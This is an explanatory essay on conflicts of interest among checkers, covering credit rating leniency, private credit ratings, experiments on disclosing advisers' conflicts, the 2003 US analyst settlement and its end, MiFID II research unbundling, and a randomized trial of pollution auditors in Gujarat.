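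Walt Disney's $2.25 billion credit line from 2005, for example, kept the same interest rate if Disney's rating fell from A+ to A. If the rating fell one more notch, to A−, the rate rose by 0.01 percentage points, which would cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. A rating agency is supposed to ignore such consequences. If it cares about its client's costs, it will be slower to downgrade Disney from A to A− than from A+ to A.

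The study followed 1,988 loans taken out by 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, about 2.6% of borrowers were downgraded. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher (about 0.12 percentage points of interest), the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about one-fourth. The agencies were particularly reluctant to downgrade borrowers when their own rating set the interest rate, and the effect was generally stronger for clients likely to bring in more fees.

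Ratings shopping can't easily explain this pattern, because Herpfer and Maturana compared the same borrower at different times, after it had already chosen its agency. They also considered whether companies facing an expensive downgrade were better at hiding bad news. Between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, commodity prices fell by half, and oil and mining companies were obviously in trouble. Even then, the agencies mainly downgraded companies for which a downgrade would cost little. This is a good test, although it relies on only 16 downgrades in those industries.

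It is less clear how much the leniency reduced the accuracy of ratings. If agencies spare some companies a deserved downgrade, those companies should be closer to default than others with the same rating. Herpfer and Maturana found this in one version of their analysis but not in their main one.

The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged more for loans with steeper penalties, where they expected the agencies to be slow. But they were also more likely to sell these loans, and the extra return had begun to disappear within about a year of a loan being made, so later buyers took on the risk without being paid for it. This part of the study covers only 75 loans, but the pattern resembles what happened with stock analysts, where large investors discounted the advice and small ones did not.

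S&P and Moody's promised to improve when they settled with the government, but Herpfer and Maturana found no change in how the agencies treated these borrowers after S&P's settlement. The study's data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled, so the study may have missed a slower improvement.

### The dispute over private credit

The newest argument is about private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds and other non-banks. US life insurers have bought a lot of it, and their holdings of hard-to-sell private bonds reached $807 billion in 2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*). An insurer can hold less capital against a loan with a good rating. Many of these loans carry private letter ratings, which only the borrower and selected investors can see, and smaller agencies such as Egan-Jones and Kroll issue most of them.

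In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for US insurance regulators, published a study of these ratings. The NAIC has an office that assesses securities itself, so it could compare its own grades with the private ones. Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026) collects press reports, mostly from the *Financial Times*, on the study and what followed. Scope compiled them for the European Union's markets regulator, and it has an interest in the outcome because it is also a rating agency.

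The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the NAIC's own. The gap was 3 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. The NAIC also looked at 109 securities that moved from its own assessment to a private rating during 2023. About 80% of them got a higher grade and 4% a lower one. All eight securities whose grade changed by six notches or more were rated by smaller agencies.

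In May 2025, Fitch cited the study in a report criticizing Kroll and other small agencies. Kroll called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of trying to win market share. By then the NAIC had taken the study off its website for more editing, and no corrected version had appeared by late October.

Kroll had reason to question what the study could prove, because an insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better grade. Most changes would therefore be upward even if every agency were honest. The NAIC's office may also be too strict, which would explain why the large agencies' ratings were nearly two notches above its own. But shopping among three honest agencies could create a gap of 2.74 notches only if each was typically off by more than three notches, and ratings that unreliable would be a problem in themselves. The difference of about one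 notch between small and large agencies is harder to explain by the NAIC's strictness, although the two groups may have rated different kinds of loans.

Much of the criticism has been about Egan-Jones. Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that the company issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. Egan-Jones has said that many of its ratings are routine updates, and that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal. In January 2026 Bermuda, where many insurers keep their reserves, removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognized agencies. In March the SEC questioned whether the company, which had applied to rate more types of debt, could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity".

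Egan-Jones replied that it is independent because it is paid mainly by investors. This defence is weaker than usual here, because an insurer that buys a loan also benefits from a high rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade company bonds that paid more interest, which investors would most like to hold with less capital.

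The company also said that its public ratings in 2024 were within 0.19 notches of another major agency's, on average, across 1,170 issuers. This is useful evidence about those ratings, but the complaints are about its private ones, which outsiders can't compare in the same way. The company added that far fewer of its privately rated loans had defaulted than their ratings implied. If the figures are right, that counts in its favour, though defaults are usually low when credit is easy to get.

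Several regulators have become more worried since. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned that smaller agencies might be inflating ratings under commercial pressure. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported in June that new research had found a systematic bias in ratings. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that by September the NAIC was tightening its solvency rules for $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, with new checks on ratings.

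One research firm estimated that life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital if private ratings were lowered to match the NAIC's. Nobody yet knows whether the private ratings are too high. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, pointed out in May 2026 that private credit on its present scale has never been through a long downturn, so most of the defaults that could show whether they are have not happened.

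## Did disclosure and separation make analysts' research more accurate?

After US regulators separated analysts from investment bankers in 2002 and 2003, analysts stopped giving their banks' clients extra "buy" recommendations, but recommendations overall became less informative. Disclosure has a weaker record than separation. The regulators introduced the two together, so most of the evidence on disclosure alone comes from laboratory experiments. Disclosure made advice worse in some of these and changed little in others.

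### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Disclosure is a common first response to a conflict of interest, partly because nobody has to give up the business that causes the conflict. The hope is that people who know about the conflict will discount the advice by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

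The experimenters divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. The guessers estimated how much money was in each of six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value and the experimenter passed it to a guesser.

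Guessers earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they missed by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. Others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. For one group of these advisers, guessers read in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess. For another group, guessers learned nothing about the adviser's pay. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

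| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict inflated them by $7.10. Guessers who were told of the conflict guessed about $6.00 below the suggestion, compared with $3.35 for those who weren't. But disclosure had raised the suggestions by $4.00, and the extra discount offset only about $2.70 of that. With disclosure, the guessers were less accurate and earned about a fifth less, while the advisers earned about a quarter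 more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and most people underestimated their value. The inflated advice happened to offset this, so guesses after disclosure averaged $18.14, even though they were individually the least accurate. Anyone who looked only at the average guess would have concluded that disclosure had worked.

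The underestimation was also a weakness of the experiment, because a guesser who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the truth. Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people, that avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The advisers knew what similar houses nearby had sold for, and each worked with the same guesser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that this time the guessers discounted the conflicted advice significantly more after disclosure, but still earned less than guessers who had no warning.

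### Why the warning backfired

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. The first, strategic exaggeration, is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The second, moral licensing, is that an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Follow-up experiments gave more support to moral licensing, because people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down for fear that obvious exaggeration would put the listener off.

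Listeners discount too little partly because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Some students first saw a suggestion of 422 million, and others saw 141 million. The experimenters warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it was random. Students' answers followed the suggestions closely, and the warnings had no significant effect.

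Even a listener who could ignore the number would have to work out how much to discount the advice. That depends on how tempting the money was and how scrupulous the adviser is, and a typical disclosure reveals neither. Most people also think of conflicts of interest as conscious corruption, so they may not discount advice from someone they believe to be honest.

Disclosure can also put social pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man offered more than 250 ferry passengers $5 to fill in a survey. They could keep the $5 or swap it for a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% chose the lottery when he gave no advice, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Passengers said they didn't want to imply that he was biased, or to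 cost him his bonus.

In a related experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest in person, but only 52% did when they heard about it from someone else. Readers of stock research don't have to turn the analyst down face to face, so they probably feel less pressure to follow the advice than a doctor's patients do.

### Where disclosure has worked better

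Other studies have not always found that disclosure does harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment in which deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers expected disclosure to have little effect on listeners and did not think it made deception more acceptable, which counts against both proposed explanations. Sah thinks that a profession's norms determine whether disclosure helps or harms. In Sah's studies of working professionals, disclosure reminded people of those norms, so it improved advice where the client was supposed to come first and worsened it where self-interest was normal.

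Disclosure has also reduced bias in experiments where advisers had a reputation to protect or listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) objects that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many recommended a number outside it. The listeners then learned the true range, so the disclosure came from someone they had just caught lying. In another, by Church and Kuang, any adviser who had lied was certain to be penalized if the listener asked for it.

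Cain has a stake in the original findings, but the objection fits stock research well. A "buy" recommendation on a stock that later falls may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky, and investors can seldom tell which. Forecasts of next quarter's earnings are closer to Koch and Schmidt's experiment, because everyone soon learns the actual figure. Disclosure should therefore work best on these short-term forecasts, which were the least biased to begin with.

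Disclosure can also help before anyone gives advice. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict sometimes avoided it so that they could report having none. This only works if the adviser can avoid the conflict. An analyst at an investment bank can't do much about the bank's other business, although the bank could change it.

Disclosure also works better when the listener can easily turn to somebody else. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people put less weight on conflicted advice when they also had unconflicted advice. Even then, disclosure seemed to work only if people received both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Patients usually have no such comparison. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group,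 sent letters disclosing doctors' financial ties to industry of $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of the recipients knew about their doctor's ties, but recipients trusted their doctors as much as patients who got no letter did, and they missed no more appointments.

### What US analysts have to certify

In April 2003, the SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), known as Regulation AC, began requiring research reports to include a statement from the analyst mainly responsible that the views in the report "accurately reflect" the analyst's personal views. The analyst must also certify that no part of their pay was, is or will be related to the report's specific recommendations. If any part is, the report must instead give the source, amount and purpose of the payment and warn that it may have influenced the recommendation.

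Brokerages must also collect similar statements every quarter about what their analysts said in public appearances. If an analyst doesn't provide one, the firm has to tell its regulator and disclose this in that analyst's reports for the next 120 days.

The SEC was responding to news reports that some analysts had told large investors one thing and published another. An analyst who did that now would be signing a false statement, which is easier to prove than bias. The rating also has to match the analysis, so an analyst can't put "buy" on the cover of a report that raises serious doubts deep inside.

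The certificate does much less to reduce sincere optimism. An analyst who honestly overrates a client could sign it truthfully, and the recommendation would be as biased as before. Readers might even trust the recommendation more because the analyst had certified that it was sincere.

### The settlement of 2003

Separation aimed to remove the bankers' influence rather than disclose it to investors. US regulators pursued it mainly through the Global Research Analyst Settlement, an agreement with ten investment banks, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined in 2004.

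According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), regulators alleged that bankers had improperly influenced research at all ten firms from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. The regulators also accused three of the firms, Merrill Lynch, Credit Suisse First Boston and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney, of publishing fraudulent reports. The ten firms settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid almost $1.4 billion in total, including $400 million from Citigroup.

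The settlement changed how the banks ran their research departments:

- Senior managers set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to the revenue that research brought to the investment bank.
- Analysts' pay could not depend, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of them.
- Analysts could not attend the meetings at which bankers pitched for business, or help to market a share sale.
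- Bankers had no say in which companies analysts covered or stopped covering.
- The two departments worked in physically separate places and could communicate only in specified circumstances, with a chaperone present.

About $432.5 million of the money paid for research from firms with no banking business. For five years, each bank had to offer its customers reports from at least three such firms, and an independent consultant made the final decision on which reports to buy. The banks also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets, so that investors could check how often an analyst had been wrong. Before this, most small investors had neither this information nor an unconflicted opinion to compare with the bank's.

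### How recommendations changed

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from before and after the settlement and the related rules. Optimistic recommendations became less common, and analysts were no longer more likely to issue them for companies that did business with their banks, which was the bias regulators had most wanted to remove.

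Affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Kadan reported that analysts in general avoided pessimism about companies that had recently sold shares, and that the underwriters' own analysts avoided it even more. The barriers stop a banker from asking for a "buy", but an analyst who doesn't want to annoy a client can still choose "hold" over "sell".

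Optimistic recommendations became more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Economists usually judge how informative a recommendation is by how much the share price moves when it comes out. Analysts could produce this pattern just by being more cautious, without knowing any more or less about the companies. Suppose an analyst covers ten stocks and correctly ranks them from 10 (best) to 1 (worst), so that the average rank is 5.5.

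| Recommendation | Before the reform | Average rank | After the reform | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Best 6 stocks | 7.5 | Best 4 stocks | 8.5 |
| Hold | Next 3 stocks | 3.0 | Next 4 stocks | 4.5 |
| Sell | Worst stock | 1.0 | Worst 2 stocks | 1.5 |

A "buy" rating used to put a stock 2 places above the average and now puts it 3 places above. A "hold" used to put a stock 2.5 places below the average, which made it a euphemism for "sell", and now puts it only 1 place below. A "sell" is also a slightly weaker signal than it was.

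This change helped investors who took recommendations literally, because a "hold" recommendation came closer to meaning that they should keep the stock. It did less for investors who, like large traders, already read every recommendation as one step less favorable than stated.

But Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall, which caution alone doesn't easily explain. In the example, a recommendation places a stock 2.4 ranks from the average both before and after the reform, once each type is weighted by how often the analyst uses it. Recommendations may have become less informative partly because many brokerages replaced their five-step scales with three-step ones, so analysts could no longer distinguish a "strong buy" from a "buy". The barriers may also have cut analysts off from what the bankers knew about a company. If so, the reform reduced bias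 partly by keeping useful information from analysts, like the rule in the earlier example that stopped an evaluator from talking to developers.

### The settlement or the end of the boom

Stock prices had been falling since 2000, so analysts would probably have issued fewer "buy" recommendations in 2003 even without new rules. The disappearance of the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts is better evidence that the rules had an effect, since both groups faced the same market. It isn't conclusive, because the slump itself may have temporarily reduced the conflict of interest. Few companies sell shares in a slump, so banks had less to gain from flattering them.

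Separating the settlement's effects from those of the other reforms is harder still. Stock exchanges and brokers' regulators tightened their rules on analysts in May 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, and Regulation AC took effect the month regulators announced the settlement. Regulation FD, a rule from October 2000, had already stopped companies from passing important news to favoured analysts, which could by itself have made recommendations less informative. Most of these rules covered the whole industry, so researchers had no unaffected US brokerages to use for comparison. Kadan and colleagues therefore attribute their results to the settlement and related regulations together.

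Their study also doesn't settle whether research became more accurate at predicting what later happened. A share price may react less to a recommendation because the analyst is less reliable, or because investors already know what the analyst will say.

### "Top picks"

With only three ratings left, analysts began to label a few of their favourite stocks "top picks". The label restored some of the detail that the shorter scale had removed, but analysts could also use it as a favour to a client. Birru and colleagues studied which use was more common in *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*. Their sample contained 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerages from 1999 to 2016, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

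Companies that analysts named as top picks were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank than companies rated an ordinary "buy". Top picks were still better investments on average, so the label was useful to investors even though the conflict of interest influenced it. Analysts were more likely to have had a strategic motive for the picks that turned out badly.

In the year after analysts made bad picks, share prices reacted less to their upgrades and downgrades, and the analysts were more likely to move to a less prestigious brokerage. Hong and Kubik's earlier study, by contrast, found that optimism had helped analysts' careers in the 1990s. The two studies measured different things, but the later result suggests that bad picks had become more damaging to analysts' careers.

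Institutions were less likely to buy the bad top picks, while individual investors could not tell them from the good ones. Sinan Gokkaya, one of the researchers, told the magazine that institutions pay for research and can talk to the analyst directly, so they learn much more than the published report contains. Individuals usually get only the report. Malmendier and Shanthikumar had found the same difference between the two groups in the 1990s. Two decades of disclosure and separation improved analysts' research, but individual investors still do not seem to know how to judge it.

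### Paying for research separately in Europe

From January 2018, EU rules known as MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, a change called unbundling. Managers had traditionally received research without a separate charge from the brokers who handled their trades, and paid for it indirectly through trading commissions. Their clients ultimately bore those commissions, so managers had little reason to ask whether a report was worth its cost. Unbundling mainly addressed the incentives created by trading commissions, not those created by underwriting fees.

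*Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that fewer analysts covered each company afterwards. The less accurate analysts tended to drop out, and those who stayed made more accurate forecasts. Coverage fell mostly at large companies. This probably did little harm, since Hong and Kacperczyk had found that losing an analyst hardly affects bias when many others remain.

This evidence of better accuracy is more direct than any for the US settlement. Even so, politicians and stock exchanges worried that small companies were getting too little research to attract investors. Britain, which had kept the rule after leaving the EU, let managers combine the payments again from August 2024. The EU has since relaxed its own version.

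### The end of the settlement

The settlement's remaining restrictions ended after more than 20 years. The banks filed motions to end them in June and December 2025. The SEC consented in early December, saying the change was in the public interest, and a federal court in New York then approved it. Under the original agreement, the restrictions would lapse once permanent rules replaced them, and a court had already loosened some of them in 2010.

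The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerages regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision, adopted the permanent rule, Rule 2241, in 2015. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not solicit banking business or be paid based on their contributions to it. Firms must keep barriers between the two departments and disclose conflicts prominently, but they no longer need a chaperone for every conversation between an analyst and a banker and can decide when to use one.

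Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts could become corrupt again, and focused on the loss of the chaperones. He gave the example of an analyst who had improperly helped solicit business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. The analyst's firm was not part of the settlement.

Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in *Time to Move On* that analysts at several settlement firms had broken the rules over the same share sale, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct. FINRA had punished firms both inside and outside the settlement under its own rules. Cook also pointed out that by the end the settlement covered only some of the original twelve firms, because others had merged or closed, while Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 additional firms. The rule is stricter in some ways, since it deals with every important conflict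 that could affect research, not only those from investment banking.

Cook was defending FINRA's own rule, but the argument about coverage is good. A restriction that applies to only a handful of banks doesn't help investors who read research from other firms. The 2014 case doesn't support either side very well, because it shows that firms broke the rules both with and without the settlement's extra restrictions. To judge the chaperones, we would need to know how often analysts at each kind of firm gave in to pressure, and enforcement cases include only those who were caught.

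Strict rules also make research more expensive to produce. Cook cites a 2022 study by SEC staff that found analyst coverage was shrinking, particularly for smaller companies, though the decline had several causes. Losing an analyst increases bias most for companies like these, which few analysts cover to begin with. A rule that makes each analyst more independent could therefore leave small companies' investors worse off if it also drives analysts away.

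The end of the settlement could give researchers a better test of separation than its beginning did. In 2003 almost every brokerage came under new rules at about the same time, but now only a few large banks have been freed from their extra restrictions, while the rules for other firms have not changed. If analysts at those banks start to favour clients more than analysts elsewhere do, the chaperones were probably useful. The comparison will be less clear if FINRA changes Rule 2241 for everyone first. FINRA has been consulting its members on research rules, but it has announced no change to Rule 2241 in its *Notices* up to late October 2026.

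## What happened when the rated party no longer chose or paid the checker?

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat became much more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them. The United States came close to making the same change to credit ratings after the 2008 crisis, but Congress chose smaller changes, which seem to have done little to improve accuracy. Rating agencies that charge investors have helped mainly by making their older rivals more careful.

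### Auditing factories in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally the plant hired and paid the auditor, with some safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

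Plants still shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

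- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

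Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

The control group's auditors had been inventing results. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same boilers, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% among plants with assigned auditors.

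Some audit firms worked for both groups at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied when the researchers had assigned the firm than when the plant had hired it. These auditors evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so the false ones were deliberate. Sincere optimism is hard to rule out with stock analysts, but it can't explain why a firm would measure soot correctly at one factory and wrongly at another.

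Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The average is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

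Plants had cause to worry about an honest report because the board punished the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Sending more government inspectors had less effect. In a parallel experiment, the team increased inspections from about two to about four a year. The preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) show that inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly.

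The trial's main limitation is that the researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, since the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But no group of plants continued with only the other three changes for comparison.

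Duflo and colleagues think that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the money and take a bribe as well. Rechecks are a weak threat while plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And if an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests, the auditor may skip them.

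### Whether the improvement lasted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's approval, which took until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price. The board still assigned auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

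However, Gujarat left out the rechecks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial, says that officials were still reading through audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official explained that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Without rechecks, the board also could not pay auditors for accuracy.

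There is little evidence on how honest the audits have been since. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 plants' audit reports from 2017 to 2019. The CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the auditors' readings did not match those from the board's own inspections and from monitors installed at the plants. Only six of the reports estimated a plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. None of the reports was available to the public. The CAG concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme was "defeated".

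This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that auditors went back to faking results. The CAG did not say whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high. Its sample also included refineries and power stations, whereas the trial covered small and medium-sized plants. The board was short of people to catch mistakes, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but as of 2019 they still let companies certify their own compliance. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign environmental auditors to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply.

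### An agency that borrowers could not dismiss

An engineer can recheck a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney a few days later. Nobody can recheck a credit rating this directly, because a company will probably repay its debts whether its chance of default is 2% or 10%. To tell whether an agency's ratings are too high, someone has to track many companies for several years. Rating reforms have therefore relied more on competing opinions and the threat of lawsuits than on rechecking.

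Some competition came from Egan-Jones, which charged investors and could rate a company without the company's consent. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied S&P's response in a sample of 588 companies that S&P already rated and that Egan-Jones began to cover between 1999 and 2011.

Xia compared S&P's ratings with an estimate of each company's chance of default based on its share price and debts. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has assets worth $150 million, and their value changes by $25 million in a typical year (one standard deviation). The assets would have to fall by two standard deviations before they no longer covered the debts. On a bell curve, the chance of that is about 2%. If the share price drops or becomes more volatile, the estimated chance of default rises, and an accurate rating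 should fall.

S&P's ratings followed these estimates only weakly before Egan-Jones covered a company. After coverage began, they became about three times as responsive, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014). Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information. The reaction to upgrades did not change significantly.

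S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating. Xia's explanation is that missing bad news a competitor has already published hurts an agency's reputation much more than missing good news. Competition from Fitch had lowered the quality of ratings, but borrowers could hire Fitch to get a better grade, whereas they couldn't get rid of Egan-Jones.

Egan-Jones may have begun covering companies when its clients became worried about them. If so, S&P would probably have watched those companies more closely anyway, and Egan-Jones would have tended to rate them lower. Xia used three further tests to establish that the coverage itself made the difference, but Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Another limitation is that Xia measured how well ratings tracked a market-based estimate, which isn't quite the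 same as how well they predicted defaults.

The companies also seem to have responded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company, while coverage by S&P had no such effect. The increase was larger where the issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

Egan-Jones's own ratings were not necessarily better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and similarly or less accurate. Some of S&P's lead may be due to Egan-Jones, if Xia is right that the competition made S&P more careful.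 An outside checker can therefore be useful even if its own ratings aren't the best, as long as the company it rates can't remove it.

### When investors want a particular rating

Investors have their own reasons to want an inaccurate rating. An investor who owns a bond (a long position) gains if its rating rises, and one who has bet against it (a short position) gains if the rating falls. An agency that knows what its biggest subscriber holds can therefore skew its ratings to please that subscriber, much as other agencies do to please borrowers.

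In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li describe an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts. The students saw a credit rating model's output for two companies and an important client's position. They gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because they would be more likely to notice it.

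The students had no career or professional reputation to lose, so the experiment can't show how strong the temptation is in practice. But the SEC found that something similar could have happened at Egan-Jones. In January 2013 it sanctioned the company for false statements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether subscribers were long or short, but staff knew some clients' positions. In at least three cases someone passed this information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

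If an agency's subscribers include both kinds of investor, the pressures may partly cancel out. They won't cancel where capital rules make most investors want high ratings. Fazeli gives this as the reason Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Charging investors may work well for ratings that people use only as advice, but badly for ratings that determine how much capital an investor must hold.

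### Asking other agencies to check

US regulators tried several times to reduce shopping for ratings while still letting borrowers choose the agency. Until 2008, a bank assembling a mortgage security could get free preliminary reviews from several agencies and pay only the one it hired. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got Moody's, S&P and Fitch to agree to charge for these reviews whether or not the bank hired them. A strict agency would then be paid for its review even if the bank hired a different one.

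The bank could still decide which agencies to ask. Lucas (2023), who worked as an analyst at both Moody's and investment banks, says in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that banks don't pay for reviews by agencies they know to be strict. Duflo and colleagues had expected the same problem in Gujarat, where a fixed fee without random assignment would have left plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

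The SEC tried a different approach in 2010 when it amended Rule 17g-5. The rule now requires the data behind a structured security to be available to rating agencies the bank did not hire. The SEC hoped some of these agencies would publish ratings without being asked. Investors would then have a second opinion, and a hired agency would be less willing to inflate its rating if a competitor could use the same data to contradict it.

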